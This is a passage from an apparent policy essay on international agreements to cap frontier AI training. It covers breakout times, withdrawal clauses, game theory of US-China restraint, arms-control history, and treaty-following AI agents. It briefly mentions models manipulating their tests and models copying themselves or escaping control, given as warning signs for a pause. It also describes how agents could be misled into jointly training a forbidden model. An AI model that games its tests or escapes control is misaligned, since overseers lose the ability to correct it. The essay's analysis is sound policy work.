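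Better algorithms shorten these times because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in two years, and a cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in about 14 days instead of 116. The 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored under the MIRI draft would need three months, instead of two years, to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. The draft's limits on research should slow this progress. If the computing needed halved every two years, the 10,000 chips would still need 58 days after two years.

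New chips also shorten breakout time, even if nobody improves a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

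Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter the follower. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it resumes its own work, which leaves the follower with 1 unit. The follower therefore risks losing 1.5 units to gain 0.7, and a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. As breakout time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and with doubled costs the agreement is never worthwhile.

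Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the same scenario, a follower that overtook the leader during a 36-month pause would still lose the race afterwards, so a breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Whatever the values, a response that is fast enough when an agreement begins may be too slow a few years later.

### Twelve months' notice or four

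Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a state may withdraw on the usual "supreme interests" grounds but must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must either place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Inspectors watch this process. After the state leaves, it can still face protective actions, including military ones. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could lead to others.

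Article XV works well if the departing state complies, because the state then leaves with no cluster larger than 16 chips. But a state leaving to build superintelligence has a strong incentive to keep its chips. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run 12 days after expelling the inspectors. A year's notice would then help only if the other parties used that year to disable or seize the chips.

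The draft also sets no timetable for surrendering the chips within the year, so a state could promise to hand them all over in the last week. Negotiators could require monthly instalments. A state with 100,000 chips would then have to give up about 8,300 in the first month, and if it missed that deadline, the others would learn its intentions eleven months before the final deadline. Article XV offers no compensation, although at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $3 billion. Buying them might persuade a state that was leaving for other reasons to hand them over.

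Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender rule goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties. It has partial precedents in Resolution 1887, which encouraged suppliers of nuclear goods to reserve the right to take them back from a state that leaves the NPT, and in the many investment treaties that protect existing investors for 10 or 20 years after a government withdraws. The continuing threat of force has less precedent. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, but there the Security Council imposed sanctions, whereas the draft would let any party decide to attack.

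Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to protect the departing state. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started building a data centre, members would need to be free to resume their own work before it caught up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that two legal scholars had compared.

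The breakout figures support Finke's reasoning if a member acts at once. Suppose the outsider will have 100,000 chips and the member already has as many. If the member gives notice on the day construction starts, both can begin training after four months and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 12 days later. If the member detects the construction two months late, it will finish two months behind. Under a 12-month notice period, it would finish eight months behind even if it detected the construction immediately. Finke says he would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

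If the departing state keeps 100,000 chips and obeys a four-month notice period, the remaining members have about 134 days before it can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That is enough time to restore suspended UN sanctions under a 30-day snapback, stop renewing chip licences or plan a military strike, but not for a ban on servicing chip factories to take full effect. Even the 12 months in the MIRI draft would barely be enough for that.

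Neither notice period restrains a state that ignores it, as North Korea did. The other parties need to respond within the breakout time that the state's existing chips allow, which is 12 or 116 days. The MIRI draft allows six days for clarification and access, which is half the breakout time for a state with 100,000 chips, not counting the time the Council needs to vote.

### Ways to gain time

The simplest way to lengthen breakout time is to reduce the number of chips a state has. Cutting its stock from 100,000 to 20,000 would lengthen a run of 10^26 FLOP from 12 days to 58. For this reason, Article VI of the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. In Gan's model, if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about 11 months instead of 19, so slowing that growth should help the agreement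 last. But having fewer chips would leave hospitals, researchers and companies with less computing for permitted work, and the shortage would make smuggled chips more valuable.

Governments could also keep chips apart. If a state had to divide its 100,000 chips among ten sites that could not train a model together, each site would need 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The state could reconnect the sites, but laying fast cables between them would take time and might be visible to inspectors. But inspectors would need ten teams instead of one, so Scher and colleagues prefer to concentrate chips in a few places that are easy to watch and disable.

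Governments that agree on their response beforehand save the weeks they would otherwise spend negotiating it. Gan estimates that each month of delay in responding shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. The parties could agree, for example, that chip licences lapse and shipments stop on the day a state expels its inspectors. An automatic response might also punish a state that kept inspectors out for a few days because of a riot or an earthquake. The parties could reduce this risk by making the first steps reversible and requiring a vote before they destroy anything.

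### The case for easy exit

Barriers to leaving an agreement also discourage governments from joining it. Finke argues that governments will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. He adds that a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement.

A government may be more willing to join an agreement if it can leave quickly. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that the agreement will benefit it by 10 units and a 20% chance that it will turn out badly. If it could not leave and would lose 50 units in the bad case, its expected result from joining is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and it stays out. If it could leave quickly and lose only 10, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and it joins. A member that leaves openly also gives the others some warning, which a secret violator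 does not.

A short notice period would make members trust each other less. If the United States could leave in four months, China would have reason to keep data centres, engineers and training plans ready, and the United States would do the same. Both countries' breakout times would then shrink, even before either government gave notice.

A compromise would let any state leave on four months' notice but require it to surrender its large clusters in instalments during that period. The MIRI draft gives new members about as long to register and consolidate their chips, so the handover should be feasible. This would reassure states that fear a permanent commitment, but not a state that wants to leave to race, which is the case Finke had in mind. The United States and China would probably refuse to surrender their chips on any timetable.

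The agreement should also prevent a state from leaving to avoid an investigation. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is fighting a war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war ends. An AI agreement could similarly delay a withdrawal while an accusation against the state is unresolved. To stop accusers from blocking a withdrawal indefinitely, it could give inspectors 60 days to reach a conclusion, extended only if the accused state had kept them out.

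## Mutual restraint between superpowers without an outside enforcer

Rules that delay withdrawal or take away chips depend on someone being able to make the departing state obey, and nobody can do that to the United States or China. Either could veto Security Council action, retaliate against sanctions, and answer an open attack with nuclear weapons. If one of them breaks an agreement, the other's main remaining response is to stop complying too. Arms control between Washington and Moscow has always rested on this threat, which has sometimes been enough to keep both sides in compliance.

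### When the threat to race is enough

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two countries separately choose whether to comply with a limit on AI or to race. Each receives R if both comply and a smaller payoff, P, if both race. If only one races, it receives the largest payoff, T, and the other receives the smallest. As in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, each country does better in any single period by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would prefer R.

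Repeating the game gives each country something to lose. Suppose both comply until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A country values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The victim needs k periods to discover the cheating. A country that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for k periods and P in every period after that. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good as cheating when

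R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right side compares what a cheating country gains in each period before discovery with what it loses in each period afterwards. If T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2, the right side is 4/8, or 0.5. With δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so restraint holds if each country would discover cheating within six periods. The victim's loss is not in the condition; it affects whether a country dares to sign an agreement, but not whether the other side will cheat.

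If a period is a year, the agreement would survive six years of undetected cheating. That sounds far too long for AI, but it is reasonable for weapons that take years to build and give their owner only a modest advantage. If leaders valued next year's payoff at 80% of this year's, the agreement would survive only three years of undetected cheating.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the threat of punishment can't sustain restraint if both countries know which round is the last. Each will race in that round because no punishment can follow. Neither then has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI agreement with a fixed expiry date would invite this reasoning unless both sides expected to renew it.

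### A race that one side can win for good

The condition assumes that cheating stops paying once the victim finds out. A secret AI project might instead finish first and give its owner a lasting advantage that no later race could reverse. Let q be the probability that this happens before discovery, and let the win be worth 20 in every later period. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when

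R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k[20q + P(1 − q)]

With the same payoffs and k = 3, the right side is about 4.17 + 13.1q. It passes 6, the value of complying, once q exceeds about 14%. Faster detection helps less than one might hope:

| Periods before discovery | Restraint fails once the chance of a permanent win exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 3% |

Even if inspectors found every violation within one period, a government that thought it had a one-in-four chance of winning in that time would not be restrained. The size of the prize matters just as much. If winning were worth 100 a period instead of 20, restraint with k = 3 would fail once q exceeded about 3%.

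In practice the chance of a win, q, also rises with the time a project stays secret, k, because the project has longer to succeed. Inspectors therefore both shorten the period of easy gains and lower the chance of a win. A limit set well below the dangerous level also lowers that chance, since a cheat has more work left after crossing it. This is the best argument for a low compute threshold such as the MIRI draft's, although a low threshold is harder to police.

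No treaty can settle what each government believes about q and the prize. If American officials expect AI to improve gradually, with China a few months behind at every step, the ordinary condition applies and restraint is fairly easy to sustain. If they expect a sudden and permanent lead, the threat to race in reply would do little to deter them, which is why MAIM relies on sabotage instead.

### If both sides fear winning

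If the winner also expects to suffer, for instance because it cannot control the AI it has built, a "win" might be worth −20 in each later period. A higher chance of winning then makes cheating less attractive.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a model that covers both situations. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most economic and military tasks, receives a prize worth A, and the other receives B. Racing makes a country more likely to be first, but it also imposes a cost, c, on both countries, representing accidents, misuse and war. If x is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one, racing against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B).

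Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Racing alone then raises the expected prize by 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 40, each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to comply, it receives 60 by complying and 44 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it receives −4 by complying and 20 by racing.

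Restraint and racing are both stable in the second case, and each country's choice depends on what it expects from the other. With these numbers, a country should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to comply. This threshold is the gain from racing alone divided by the shared cost (24/40). A larger shared cost reduces the confidence each country needs in the other, so if the cost rose to 240, 10% would be enough.

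The result depends on the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore cannot reduce the danger by holding back. If a second racer added to the danger, a country worried about it might hold back even while its rival raced.

Babic and Wong (2026) similarly describe the competition as a stag hunt, in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but either can catch a rabbit alone. In their account, the stag is partly preventing shared mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict or an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

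The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) go further, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can verify and report on such constraints and have them independently audited.

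Their conclusion follows if both governments think the shared danger outweighs the advantage of leading in AI, and there is little evidence that they do. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". It also describes an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who warned that AI threatens China's political security and infrastructure but singled out models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that fears its rival's AI more than its own has a reason to race, even if it agrees that AI is dangerous. Joint research on loss of control might do more to change these beliefs than another round of talks on principles.

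### Whether anyone could check

Even if both governments preferred restraint, each would have to believe that the other was complying. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, does not think this is possible. According to the Associated Press, he said of China in September 2026, "We don't have trust and we can't verify", and contrasted this with Cold War nuclear arms control. He also said that China had already rejected slowing down.

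Before Xi's visit to Washington, an account linked to China's state media wrote that serious talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. The White House accord would hardly satisfy that condition, because nobody can enforce it. Congress could satisfy it without any Chinese concession by passing a law with penalties. Foreign officials could then read the law and follow the court cases.

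Sacks's objection is strongest against small projects. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that has proposed a pause on frontier training accept that a small model trained on one computer may be undetectable. They reply that training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The owner would have to convince the world for all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers.

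What inspectors can verify therefore depends on the compute limit the agreement sets. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, 300,000 chips perform about 10^28 in a year, which is 10,000 times the MIRI draft's limit. An agreement that banned only runs of that size would be much easier to verify than one that banned the week-long run in the warehouse. But it would also let both countries train any smaller model, and better algorithms would keep making those models more capable.

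The same group proposes changing the hardware to make inspection easier. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, in some cases with the model built into the circuits. Governments would then retire the older chips. These changes would lengthen the time a violator needed to rebuild its capacity, but the older chips would remain a danger until they were retired. The group does not claim that a pause could last forever, but suggests it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

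Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement needs only to make cheating detectable and unattractive enough that complying is the better option. The prisoner's dilemma supports her view, because the condition for restraint accounts for a delay before cheating is discovered and can hold even when that delay is long. The support is weaker if a single undetected project could win the race.

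### Unequal rivals

The model gives both countries the same payoffs, but the United States leads in AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. In the model, if compliance is worth only 4 to the follower instead of 6, restraint survives two periods of undetected cheating instead of six. A threat that cut the follower's payoff in an open race from 2 to 0 would extend this to four periods. But China has shown that it can answer trade pressure with its own, which would lower the American payoff as well.

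The leader could instead reward compliance. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds. In the model, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Such a deal would be difficult for a White House that still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

There is some disagreement over whether a close AI race helps two superpowers restrain each other. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries would then reach transformative AI at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but a close race also makes it harder to keep, because a short burst of cheating could change the leader.

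A country that is behind in AI may gain less from breaking an agreement to slow down if it relies on learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. On that estimate, the United States could slow its companies somewhat without any agreement and still keep its lead. The second figure deserves less weight than the first because it describes a hypothetical situation that cannot be observed. The estimate also offers China little reassurance, because American developers would not lose similar help if Chinese developers slowed down.

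### What happened between Washington and Moscow

The American record with Moscow offers a test of mutual restraint between nuclear powers that could not punish each other. The results are mixed. The treaty limiting missile defences survived a clear Soviet violation, while the treaty banning medium-range missiles did not survive a Russian one. New START, the last limit on the two countries' long-range weapons, kept some effect for years after inspections stopped and then expired. (The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention that forbade one.)

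In 1983, an American satellite photographed an unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, years before it could have operated. The Soviet government said the radar would track spacecraft, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The United States formally called it a violation but kept observing the treaty. It also told the Soviet Union that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. Soviet officials, for their part, complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

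In 1987 the Soviet government let members of Congress and journalists visit the site, and then halted construction. It offered to turn the building into an international space centre, but the United States refused. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had plainly violated the treaty. This admission came six years after the radar was discovered, but the Soviet Union never got any use out of the radar. The two countries signed START, their treaty on long-range weapons, in July 1991.

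The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the right to inspect ended ten years later. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They said Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It also fired the missile over short distances from a mobile launcher. By combining the two kinds of test, the officials said, Russia developed a mobile missile with a banned range.

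The United States first accused Russia publicly in 2014, six years after the tests began, and did not name the missile until 2017. Russia denied the accusation and replied that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire forbidden missiles. The United States tried diplomacy, then sanctions on two Russian arms companies and research on a missile of its own. In December 2018 its NATO allies endorsed the accusation, and Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia displayed a missile that it said could fly only 480 kilometres, but made no other concession. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

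That withdrawal carried out the threat on which mutual restraint depends, but it did not bring Russia back. Russian leaders had complained for more than a decade that the treaty bound them but not neighbours such as China, which was building large numbers of medium-range missiles, and American commanders had begun to make the same complaint. Because both parties had come to value the treaty less, ending it was a weak punishment. In the model, if R fell from 6 to 3 while T and P stayed at 10 and 2, restraint would require discovering a violation within one period, and the United States took several years.

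New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, after Western governments had armed Ukraine for a year, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would respect the limits. The United States responded in steps by withholding data on its own forces and refusing inspections, and said it would reverse each step if Russia resumed participation.

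Neither the United States nor Russia rushed to deploy more warheads over the next three years, although American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit. Both had satellites that could count missile silos and bombers, and adding many warheads takes time and money. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The dispute over Ukraine had ended the inspections, even though neither side had a strong reason to exceed the limits.

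The Krasnoyarsk case went well mainly because the violation was easy to see, slow to complete and easy to reverse, and because the Soviet Union wanted another agreement. The United States could apply pressure by withholding START, without ending the ABM Treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in better relations also mattered, and it is hard to say whether an earlier Soviet leader would have given way. By contrast, the 9M729 missile could be hidden, Russia wanted the weapon itself, and by 2018 Moscow did not want any new deal badly enough to give it up.

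An AI violation would resemble the 9M729 missile more than the radar. Chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes, just as one missile can fit a legal launcher and an illegal one, and a government could keep denying what they were for. A half-built data centre is more like the radar because satellites can see it for months before it runs, which is a good reason to limit buildings and chips as well as training. The superpowers might also keep a second agreement in reserve, as the United States did with START, so that they have something to withhold in a dispute over the first. The second agreement could cover sharing the benefits of AI, for example, or trade in chips.

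### Small reciprocal steps

Rivals can begin with limits that would do little harm to either side if the other cheated. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without inspecting each other, although American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its promised cuts.

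With smaller steps, a deceived country loses less, both countries learn something about each other's honesty, and breaking a promise is less likely to win the race outright. For instance, the two governments could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors, and open a second only after the first visits had gone well. Smaller steps do not automatically make cheating less attractive, though. A step with a tenth of the benefits may also carry a tenth of the temptation, in which case the condition for restraint is unchanged.

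The 2024 US-China pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was an even smaller step. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce it, but not adherence. Each already thought the restraint was wise. The pledge might be a model for modest understandings on AI, but it offers little help with limits on training, where each side has a strong reason to cheat.

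The dialogue the United States and China began in 2026 is also modest. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the talks and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Such measures were useful to the American and Soviet navies after 1972, when an agreement on incidents at sea gave their officers rules for avoiding collisions and a yearly meeting to discuss close calls.

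According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Common test methods would be valuable later, because two governments that measure danger differently would struggle to agree on when to stop.

### Agreed warning signs

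Wagman proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on signs that a dangerous capability was approaching, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples of signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing. The slowdown or pause would begin before a model could copy itself or escape control, because afterwards might be too late.

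If governments agreed in advance on which warning signs require a pause, they would not have to argue about it during a crisis, and they could dispute a measurement instead of trading vague accusations. But most of these signs appear inside laboratories, and the laboratories would be the ones reporting them. A laboratory that reported honestly would be the first to stop, so its government would have a reason to ignore the signs. The agreement could pause both countries whenever either reported a sign, so that honest reporting would not put a country at a disadvantage. The country that was behind would then gain by raising false alarms, so inspectors would have to confirm each report before the pause spread to the other country.

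Mistakes would be common even if both sides acted in good faith. If a warning sign has a 5% chance of appearing wrongly in any month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Under a grim trigger, any false alarm that one side mistook for cheating would end the agreement permanently. A milder rule would let both sides race for a while and then return to compliance. In the first numerical example, where cheating is discovered after three periods, five periods of racing are enough to cancel the gain from it.

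That milder rule suits tariffs, which governments can lower again, but five periods of racing to build superintelligence might finish the project the agreement was meant to prevent. A superpower would do better to answer a suspected violation with a reversible step in another field, such as stopping shipments of chips or tools, and to race only if it has confirmed a violation.

### Agents that refuse forbidden orders

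A newer proposal would build some of the restraint into the AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to obey instructions except those that would breach a designated treaty. It calls this a "self-executing commitment mechanism" because compliance would not depend on a new decision by each official. The article focuses on agents that states use and leaves those of private companies for later.

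The proposal addresses two problems with AI agreements. Inspectors who watch everything a government's AI agents do would learn military and commercial secrets, so governments will resist such inspection. Agents might also find loopholes in a treaty faster than lawyers could close them, whether or not they were ordered to. If each side could confirm that the other's agents follow the treaty, it might need to see much less of what those agents do. The agents could also apply the treaty in their ordinary work, for example by refusing to order chips for an undeclared data centre.

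As laboratories hand more of their research to AI agents, the agents' refusal to help build a forbidden model would become more of an obstacle to cheating. A government that wanted such a model would have to use human engineers or build a separate set of agents. Either option would take time and add to the number of people who knew, which would increase the chance of discovery.

The weak point is confirming that all of a government's agents follow the treaty. It could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and run others elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to know which software runs on which chips. A government could also mislead agents that do follow the treaty. Five agents might each launch a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the MIRI draft's ban threshold, without knowing that the runs would together train one model on 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To recognise and refuse a violation, an agent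 would need reliable information about the whole project, which its owner controls.

Agents would also have to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having them apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or special rules with an arbitration body. Either would help with unclear cases, such as whether producing answers during reinforcement learning counts as training. But if American and Chinese agents read the same clause differently, the two governments would still have a dispute over interpretation, repeated across thousands of decisions a day.

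## When enforcement threats produce secrecy or faster racing

Instead of obeying a threat, a government can hide the forbidden project, hurry to finish it before anyone responds, or stay out of the agreement so that it has nothing to violate. Each reaction would leave different signs. A state that hides its project will move work to undeclared sites and show inspectors less, while a state that hurries will spend more and skip safety tests. If threats keep states from joining, the countries most likely to build forbidden systems will be missing from the agreement.

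### How a threat can backfire

Suppose a forbidden project is worth 40 units to a state. If the state builds it at a known site, others have a 0.7 chance of detecting the violation. The state can spend 10 units to build at a secret site instead, which lowers the chance of detection to 0.3. In either case, others respond to a detected violation with probability 0.6.

If the response imposes a penalty of 30 units, the expected penalty is 12.6 at the known site and 5.4 at the secret one. Hiding lowers the expected penalty by 7.2 units but uses up 10, so the state violates openly. If the penalty is 100 units, the expected penalty at the known site rises to 42, more than the project is worth. At the secret site, the expected penalty of 18 plus the 10 units spent on hiding comes to 28, less than the project is worth, so the state goes ahead there. If the penalty is between about 42 and 167 units,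 the state hides its project but does not give it up.

Whether a threat of enforcement makes a state hurry depends on how long the coalition would take to respond. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes four weeks with safety tests and three without. The project then takes 40 weeks with every test and 30 with none. If the coalition takes 50 weeks to respond, the state has no reason to hurry. If the coalition takes 35 weeks, the state can finish in time by skipping the tests in five stages. If it takes 25, skipping every test would not help. The pressure to cut safety is greatest when the response would arrive just after week 30, because the state can then finish in time only by skipping nearly every test.

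The International Criminal Court, which can prosecute leaders for war crimes, provides evidence that penalties discourage states from joining agreements. In *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin (2013) found that peaceful democracies were the most likely to join, while undemocratic states with weak courts and a history of political violence tended to stay out. Those governments had the most to fear from a prosecutor, though they may also have had other reasons for staying out.

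### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 is the best-studied case of an attack followed by secrecy. Braut-Hegghammer used several new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Without the reactor to produce plutonium, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower. The new programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

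The programme also grew. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who left for the United States, said in 2003 that its staff had risen from 400 to 7,000 and its funding from $400 million to $10 billion. His figures are doubtful because former colleagues accused him of exaggerating, but inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a large enrichment effort that the IAEA had missed.

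Defenders of the attack can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when that war began. How much the attack contributed to the delay depends on what the reactor would have achieved. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had misused it. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980 and might have started a weapons programme anyway.

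Iraq also hurried its nuclear weapons program when threatened. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition began to assemble, Iraqi leaders ordered a crash effort to make one bomb within months. They planned to use enriched uranium from reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were monitoring. The coalition's bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

States have targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* concluded that such attacks could delay a programme, but that the conditions behind past successes were unlikely to recur. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, and that states with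 advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying their efforts. The United States and China, the most skilled states in AI, might respond to an attack in the same way.

Comparing attacked states with unattacked ones would be misleading, however. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States attacked when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and fear of retaliation or condemnation did not explain which states held back. Governments that seem dangerous in these ways may also be the most determined to get a bomb, so some would have hidden their programs even if they had not been attacked.

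### Iran since June 2025

Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, American intelligence agencies consistently judged that it was not building a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*. Iran had undergone 493 inspections in the preceding year, Kommersant reported. But it had already restricted inspectors' access, ending their short-notice visits in 2021 and removing some of their cameras in 2022.

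Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks. In September 2025 it agreed to let inspectors return to some sites, but it cancelled that agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board demanded information about Iran's uranium and the bombed facilities (Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025)). So the attacks were the main cause of the suspension, and diplomatic pressure later ended an attempt to restore cooperation.

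By November 2026 U.N. inspectors were visiting only Iran's Bushehr power plant. They could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the June 2025 attacks began, but had to cancel. The U.N. nuclear agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

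Renewed enrichment would be the strongest evidence of faster work, and there was none by late 2026. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). In July, American officials told *The New York Times* that the 2025 attacks would have delayed the programme by only about six months if Iran had started rebuilding at once, which it had not done, according to Iran International's account of the same report. But without access, inspectors would probably miss a small secret plant, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence than it would have been before the war.

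Iran has moved some centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex that American officials think is too deep for their conventional bombs. In July, the officials believed Iran mainly wanted to protect the machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites despite diplomacy*, satellite images showed more construction there by October, which the retired American general Jack Keane considers part of an effort to rebuild the programme. Grossi's statement covered only the damaged sites, so it does not contradict Keane.

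The war may also have changed what Iran's leaders want. American intelligence agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is much more interested in a bomb than his father was, although most of their information about his views dates from before the war (Mint's *US-Iran war*). In late November, Iran was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its parliament was preparing a law to leave it.

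Supporters of the attacks emphasise their effect on other countries. The security strategist Matthew Kroenig argues that leaders everywhere must now expect that a secret weapons programme could bring a devastating confrontation with the United States, which The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes. He may be right, but nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start. Those leaders can also see that nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested a weapon.

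### Soviet biological weapons

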